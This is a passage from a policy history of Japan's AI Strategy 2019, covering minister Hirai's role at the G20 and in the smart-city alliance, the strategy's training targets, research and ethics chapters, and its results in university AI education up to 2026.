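The communications ministry's list of those present at Tsukuba names Ishida, Seko, Kono and two of Ishida's junior ministers, but not Hirai. He could have been among the "other ministerial officials" at the end of the list, though it would be odd not to name a cabinet minister. Iida's slides list the same three ministers, again without Hirai, at the leaders' special event on the digital economy in Osaka. The Brussels statement is also consistent with his absence from Tsukuba, since it announced that Ansip would go there but mentioned no plan for Hirai to go.

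On 11 June, two days after the G20 meeting in Tsukuba, the Promotion Council met to adopt AI Strategy 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Ishida reported on the G20. He said that he, Seko and Kono had chaired the Tsukuba meeting and that the ministers' statement included AI principles. He also said he had urged the other governments to start considering what kind of society they wanted in the age of AI, given the fears about jobs and inequality, and that many had agreed. Hirai, who was running the council meeting, made no comment on the report and called on the agriculture minister.

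These records show no direct role for Hirai in drafting, negotiating or presenting the G20's AI text. His talks with Karliczek and Ansip may have made it easier for Europeans to support Japan's theme, but Germany had already backed AI principles at the OECD, and the EU had its own. Japan led the G20's discussion of AI, in line with the aim he had stated in March, but it did so through other ministers and with the OECD's principles.

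### The smart-city alliance

Hirai played a clearer part in a G20 project on smart cities, which use sensors and data to run services such as transport and energy. On 29 March he told the Promotion Council that Japan was discussing cooperation with other countries before the June meeting, and that he would work on this with the communications and industry ministers. On 11 June he said Japan would propose a global alliance of smart cities at the G20.

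In their Tsukuba statement, the G20 ministers said that cities could join a "Global Smart City Coalition" planned for October, and that smart-city projects should take account of transparency, resilience, privacy, security, efficiency and interoperability. They also encouraged cities to share their experience, as G20 groups representing business and city governments had recommended. C4IR Japan, a centre linked to the World Economic Forum, quotes the statement in a presentation inviting cities to join the coalition.

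On 27 June the World Economic Forum (2019) announced that it would act as secretariat. It said the project was needed because there were no global rules for the data that traffic cameras and other sensors collect in public places. Koichi Akaishi, a senior science official in the Cabinet Office, said on behalf of the Japanese government in the announcement that Japan was proud to have championed the cause. Ichiro Hara of Keidanren thanked the G20 for heeding the business group's call for an alliance. Hirai promoted the idea within the government and his officials promoted it abroad, but he was not its only sponsor.

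The alliance matters for AI mainly because cities can use AI to analyse what their cameras and sensors record. It started work in October 2019 with fifteen networks of cities and planned to develop and test common policies on such data, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unprecedented Global Alliance for Smart City Technology Launched to Counter Growing Tensions* (2019). Hirai had left office in September. In November 2020 the alliance's roadmap was published, a set of model policies based on what leading cities were already doing, and 36 cities agreed to try it first (World Economic Forum, 2020).

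## AI Strategy 2019 and what came of it

When Hirai asked ministers to adopt the Social Principles on 29 March 2019, he also showed them a draft of the national AI strategy, which Anzai's panel had finished two weeks earlier. The 43-page proposal, mostly bullet points, covers education, the use of AI in industry and public services, research, data and ethics. The panel had marked some passages as under negotiation and left empty circles in the smart-city plans where the number of sites should be. Officials had until June to turn the draft into government policy.

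### Education first

Hirai presented the education part of the strategy to the CSTI on 18 April. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he called it the most important part and again compared mathematics, data science and AI to reading, writing and the abacus. He said every pupil should have a computer, and that by 2025 all of the roughly 500,000 students in each university year should be able to learn the basics of AI, with the help of a standard curriculum and online courses. He wanted the most gifted to have freedom, practice on real problems and more chances to work abroad.

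The outside members liked the plan but worried about what teachers would teach. Motoko Kotani, a mathematician at Tohoku University, recalled writing papers in the 1980s on a bulky computer and saving them on eight-inch floppy disks. She expected several unforeseen jumps in AI that would soon make current techniques outdated, so she wanted students to learn mathematical and logical thinking instead of cramming those techniques. Hiromichi Shinohara, chairman of the telecoms company NTT, thought reading comprehension and logic had to come first.

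Abe promised that by 2025 there would be one computing specialist for every four primary and middle schools and one in every high school. He also promised more public money for universities that brought AI into their courses or entrance examinations. The final strategy tied universities' general subsidies to AI teaching, whereas the March proposal had only offered support to some of these universities.

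### What the government changed

The Promotion Council adopted the strategy without objection on 11 June, in a 16-minute meeting that began at 8:21 a.m. The ministers also approved a biotechnology strategy and a draft of the government's wider innovation strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Hirai spoke about the AI strategy for a few sentences, naming basic literacy for the whole population, world-leading research, the use of AI in society, and trust and security. Takeshi Iwaya, the defence minister, called AI a potential "game changer" for defence, although the strategy gives his ministry no task.

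In the slides for the meeting, *ＡＩ戦略 2019（案）【概要】*, Hirai (2019) kept December's example of a recruitment system that learns to prefer men but dropped the example of a road sign that fooled an AI system.

Officials had also changed the substance since March. The experts' first aim had been a society in which people master AI and avoid both depending on it too much and being controlled by it. The Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019) replaces this passage with the three values of the Social Principles. The values also include a warning against over-dependence, but the only control they mention is people using AI to control others. The experts' wording allowed for AI itself being in control.

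Most of the other changes made the plan easier to carry out. Officials named the ministries responsible for nearly every measure and moved many deadlines. The deadline for a national system to support care workers moved from 2019 to 2021. The one for better weather forecasting moved from 2022 to 2030, though the goal now included putting the technology into use. The experts had wanted a way to diagnose crop pests from images in practical use by 2022, but the government promised only research and trials by then. It also dropped a plan to teach AI literacy to all 1,800 or so researchers at the national agricultural research organisation. A few deadlines moved earlier, such as the one for a shared data system for ports, from 2022 to 2020.

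The government also asked more of companies in one respect. The experts had wanted companies to write and follow their own AI principles, but the final text calls on them to comply with the Social Principles directly. It also calls on them to offer skilled people internationally competitive pay. It provides no way to enforce either request.

### Why the drafters thought Japan had fallen behind

AI Strategy 2019 said that Japan was not competitive enough in AI and was losing ground while American and Chinese companies competed for dominance. Japanese researchers had been slow to use large datasets and computing power, and their institutes had developed separately, with little work across fields. According to the strategy, Japan could no longer do all the AI research it needed alone. As in the 2018 action plan, the government placed its hopes in data from factories, farms and hospitals that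 nobody had yet collected systematically.

AI Strategy 2019 also warned that Japanese machines might end up as terminals for someone else's platform, because profits were moving from equipment to the services that run on it. It left online shopping and social networks, where the American and Chinese companies were strongest, for later consideration.

The strategy set four goals. Japan would train more people per capita for the age of AI than any other country, and attract talent from abroad. It would lead the world in applying AI to physical industries such as medicine, farming and manufacturing. It would develop technology that lets people of all backgrounds take part in society, and it would lead an international network for AI research and education. The first goal compares Japan with other countries, but the strategy contains no figures for them, so it gives no way to tell whether Japan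 has met that goal.

AI Strategy 2019 suggested labour productivity as a measure for the second goal. It said Japan would need nominal productivity growth of a little over 6% every year to match the United States, Germany and France in about ten years. It gave 2017 output per hour, adjusted for price levels, as $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany, $67.8 in France and $47.5 in Japan. American output per hour was therefore about 1.52 times Japan's, and closing that gap in ten years would take growth of about 4.25% a year if American productivity stood still.

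The other countries would be growing as well. The drafters did not state what growth they assumed for them, but 2% a year fits their result:

required growth = 1.02 × (72.0 ÷ 47.5)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 6.3%

The same calculation gives 6.0% for Germany and 5.7% for France. Japan's output per hour would have to rise by about 85% in a decade to catch up with the United States. The drafters conceded that this would require policies beyond AI and an extremely bold restructuring of industry. The figure shows the size of the gap but does not estimate what AI could add.

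### The training targets

The March proposal already included the targets for students and experts, but it listed a target for working adults only as under consideration. The government added that number. Footnotes in the strategy give the basis for the less obvious figures.

| People a year, by 2025 | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Basic literacy, high school | All high-school graduates |
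| 500,000 | Basic literacy, higher education | All university and technical college graduates |
| 1,000,000 | Basic and practical skills, working adults | A quarter of the workforce over ten years, less new graduates |
| 250,000 | Able to apply AI in their own field | All science and medical students, 30% of those in humanities and social sciences |
| 2,000 | Expert | About 6,000 large companies |
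| 100 of the 2,000 | Top level | About 500 industries |

The figure of 250,000 is based on the number of university students in each field. Science, engineering, agriculture and medical subjects had about 160,000 students in each year. The humanities and social sciences had about 370,000, 30% of which is about 110,000. Adding 160,000 and 110,000 gives 270,000, which the drafters apparently rounded down to 250,000, or half of all graduates.

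The goal for working adults was to reach a quarter of the workforce of about 60 million, or 15 million people, in ten years. New graduates would account for 5 million of them, leaving 10 million, or a million a year.

The targets for experts have a looser basis. AI Strategy 2019 sets the target of 2,000 a year with reference to the number of companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, about 6,000. That would be enough to train one expert for each such company every three years. Similarly, training 100 top-level people a year would provide one for each of 500 industries in five years. The strategy does not explain why a company or an industry would need one.

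None of these figures was based on a count of the jobs employers wanted to fill. When Nitta presented the action plan in 2018, he at least compared its measures with an estimated shortage. The new targets were easier to explain and to turn into university places, but meeting them would not show that Japan had enough people with the right skills.

### Priority fields and research

The government chose five fields in which to use AI first: health and care, agriculture, infrastructure and disaster prevention, transport and logistics, and regional development through smart cities. All five reflect the needs of an ageing country with fewer workers and old bridges and roads. The government aimed for nearly all farmers to use data in their work by 2025. It also aimed for 20% of the bodies that manage infrastructure to adopt AI or other new inspection technology by 2020, and for all of them to do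 so by 2030.

The strategy gave three national institutes leading roles in research. RIKEN's AI centre would concentrate on theory, the communications institute NICT on language and the brain, and the AI centre at the industrial research institute AIST on putting research into practice. A new network would connect them with universities and other laboratories. The education ministry planned to develop, by 2030, an "AI scientist" that would form hypotheses, plan and run experiments on cells, and check the results. The communications ministry planned to develop, by 2050, a computer design that imitates the brain.

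The drafters wanted Japan to become known for "Trusted Quality AI", meaning reliable AI of high quality. They saw it as a way both to honour the Social Principles and to gain a competitive advantage. It consisted of four research projects, all due in fiscal 2025:

- Privacy: ways of protecting personal data so that it can circulate more freely.
- Bias: theory and techniques for removing bias from data, algorithms and the way people operate a system.
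- Explanation: an account of why deep learning works, and tools that show the grounds for a system's judgement.
- Quality assurance: for risky uses, setting out the purposes an AI system serves and then measuring its quality within that range.

The bias project improved on the March proposal, where the item on AI's ethical problems had led only to work on privacy. The approach to quality suits a system with one job, such as finding cracks in a bridge. It is much harder to apply to the general-purpose chatbots that spread after 2022, since nobody can list everything people will use them for. The project in the research plan that comes closest to human control is on smoother handovers of tasks between people and highly autonomous AI.

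### One page on ethics

The ethics chapter of AI Strategy 2019 fills a single page near the end. It warns that pursuing convenience too far could make AI's harmful effects worse, and says that preventing this would take high ethical standards rooted in culture. Most of the page lists what other governments and international bodies were doing.

The chapter contains two measures. Five government bodies were to establish the seven principles in Japan by fiscal 2020, and a slightly larger group was to build a multilateral framework for AI principles by fiscal 2021. The framework would include work against "ethics dumping", which means doing unethical research in countries with looser rules. The experts had raised this in March as a medical issue. The strategy does not define what counts as establishing a principle, so almost any activity could meet the first measure.

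Another chapter lists agreement on AI ethics at the G20 as a task for fiscal 2019. G20 ministers had reached that agreement in Tsukuba days before the council adopted the strategy.

### The first year

In its draft follow-up of 22 June 2020, the government rated progress as broadly on schedule. Across the six chapters, it counted 77 of the 89 measures due in fiscal 2019 as having gone to plan. Research had the lowest share, with 11 of 16. In infrastructure, 35% of the managing bodies had adopted new inspection technology, above the target of 20%. The research network had 109 member institutions within about six months.

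The government gave these marks to its own work, and many of the measures were tasks such as writing a guideline or a timetable. But officials acknowledged that most of the schemes intended for all students or all citizens had been too small, and that problems with applications for pandemic payments had exposed how badly public data systems were connected. On ethics, they cited guidelines from the communications and agriculture ministries, the new university curriculum and coverage in official white papers.

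In April 2020 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation that includes many internet companies, said the strategy had high ideals and large goals but thought it would not change how companies invested or how individuals behaved. The federation suggested setting a target on the order of 100 trillion yen for the size of the AI industry, introducing new laws on data, and improving conditions for teachers.

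### University courses

The certification scheme for university courses is the strategy's clearest result. Hirai had announced it in December 2018, and the strategy set a timetable. The education ministry began certifying basic courses in fiscal 2021 and applied courses in fiscal 2022, each a year late. The ministry's summaries for August 2024, 2025 and 2026 give the number of programmes and roughly how many students in each year could take them.

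| August | Basic programmes | Basic places | Applied programmes | Applied places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 494 | 500,000 | 243 | 190,000 |
| 2025 | 592 | 550,000 | 366 | 250,000 |
| 2026 | 655 | 610,000 | 421 | 290,000 |

Japan met both university targets on time, measured by the number of places. But the strategy aimed for every student to learn the basics, and a place only gives a student the opportunity to do so. According to the University of Fukui's *2024 年度「数理・データサイエンス・AI 教育プログラム」自己点検・評価結果* (2025), 408 of 3,435 eligible students there completed the basic programme in 2024. The 3,435 probably include every year of study, in which case 408 is somewhat less than half of one year's students. None of the 2,373 engineering students eligible for the applied programme had finished it. This is one university with some very new courses, so the national rate could be much higher or lower.

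The courses also vary widely. Among the programmes newly certified in 2026, the basic ones require one to five credits. The applied ones range from two credits at a health and welfare university to 32 in a computing faculty, yet a place on either counts equally towards the 250,000. In a talk in January 2026, Shingo Imagawa of the education ministry reported that 51.4% of universities and colleges had a certified basic programme and 21.7% had an applied one.

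### School computers and the pandemic

The strategy had less to do with the change that most families noticed, a computer for every pupil. In June 2019 it called for a target and a roadmap, and left open whether some pupils would bring their own devices. The government funded the computers that December in an economic stimulus package, with a deadline of fiscal 2023 for primary and middle schools. After the pandemic closed schools in early 2020, it brought the deadline forward to fiscal 2020, and by the spring of 2021 nearly all municipalities had the devices.

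The plan therefore existed before the pandemic, and the strategy helped prepare it, but the pandemic explains its speed. The 2020 follow-up also treated the timing as a coincidence. It called for the government to check whether the computers improved teaching, so that their use would not be a passing fashion.

A compulsory high-school computing subject, "Informatics I", started in 2022, but the education ministry had decided on it before Hirai took office. AI Strategy 2019 called for AI in the teaching materials and for the subject's inclusion in the national university entrance test. The subject was added to the test in January 2025.

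### Japan's position since 2019

Japan has not caught up in the digital competitiveness ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, which Imagawa cited. It fell from 23rd in 2019 to 32nd in 2023 and recovered to 30th out of 69 economies in 2025. Japan came fifth for school mathematics but 65th for digital and technological skills and 67th for the use of big data. Imagawa also cited a survey by a government-affiliated IT agency, which found that companies' shortage of people to lead digital projects was getting worse each year.

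This does not show that the strategy failed. The ranking covers much more than AI, and Japan might have dropped further without the new courses, whose first students have only recently started work. Still, Japan ranks near the bottom for skills and for using data, even though its pupils are good at mathematics and it has enough university places. That suggests the problem lies at least partly in companies, which the strategy had few means of changing.

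### After Hirai

Hirai left office on 11 September 2019, when Abe reshuffled his cabinet, and Naokazu Takemoto took over the IT and science portfolios. Suga brought Hirai back a year later to lead the government's digital reforms. In September 2021 Hirai became the first minister in charge of the new Digital Agency, a post he held for about a month. He then headed the LDP's digital policy headquarters. Its AI project team heard from Matsuo, Ataka and Kitano in early 2023 and called for a new national strategy.

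The government had updated the 2019 strategy twice by then. The April 2022 version kept the four goals and added a fifth, on preparing for disasters and pandemics. The training targets also became part of a separate programme for regional digital development.

The AI law of May 2025 gave this work a legal basis for the first time. It created a headquarters of all the ministers, led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but cannot fine them.

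The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. It aims to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Like AI Strategy 2019 under Hirai, the plan starts from the finding that Japan was behind other countries in both development and use.
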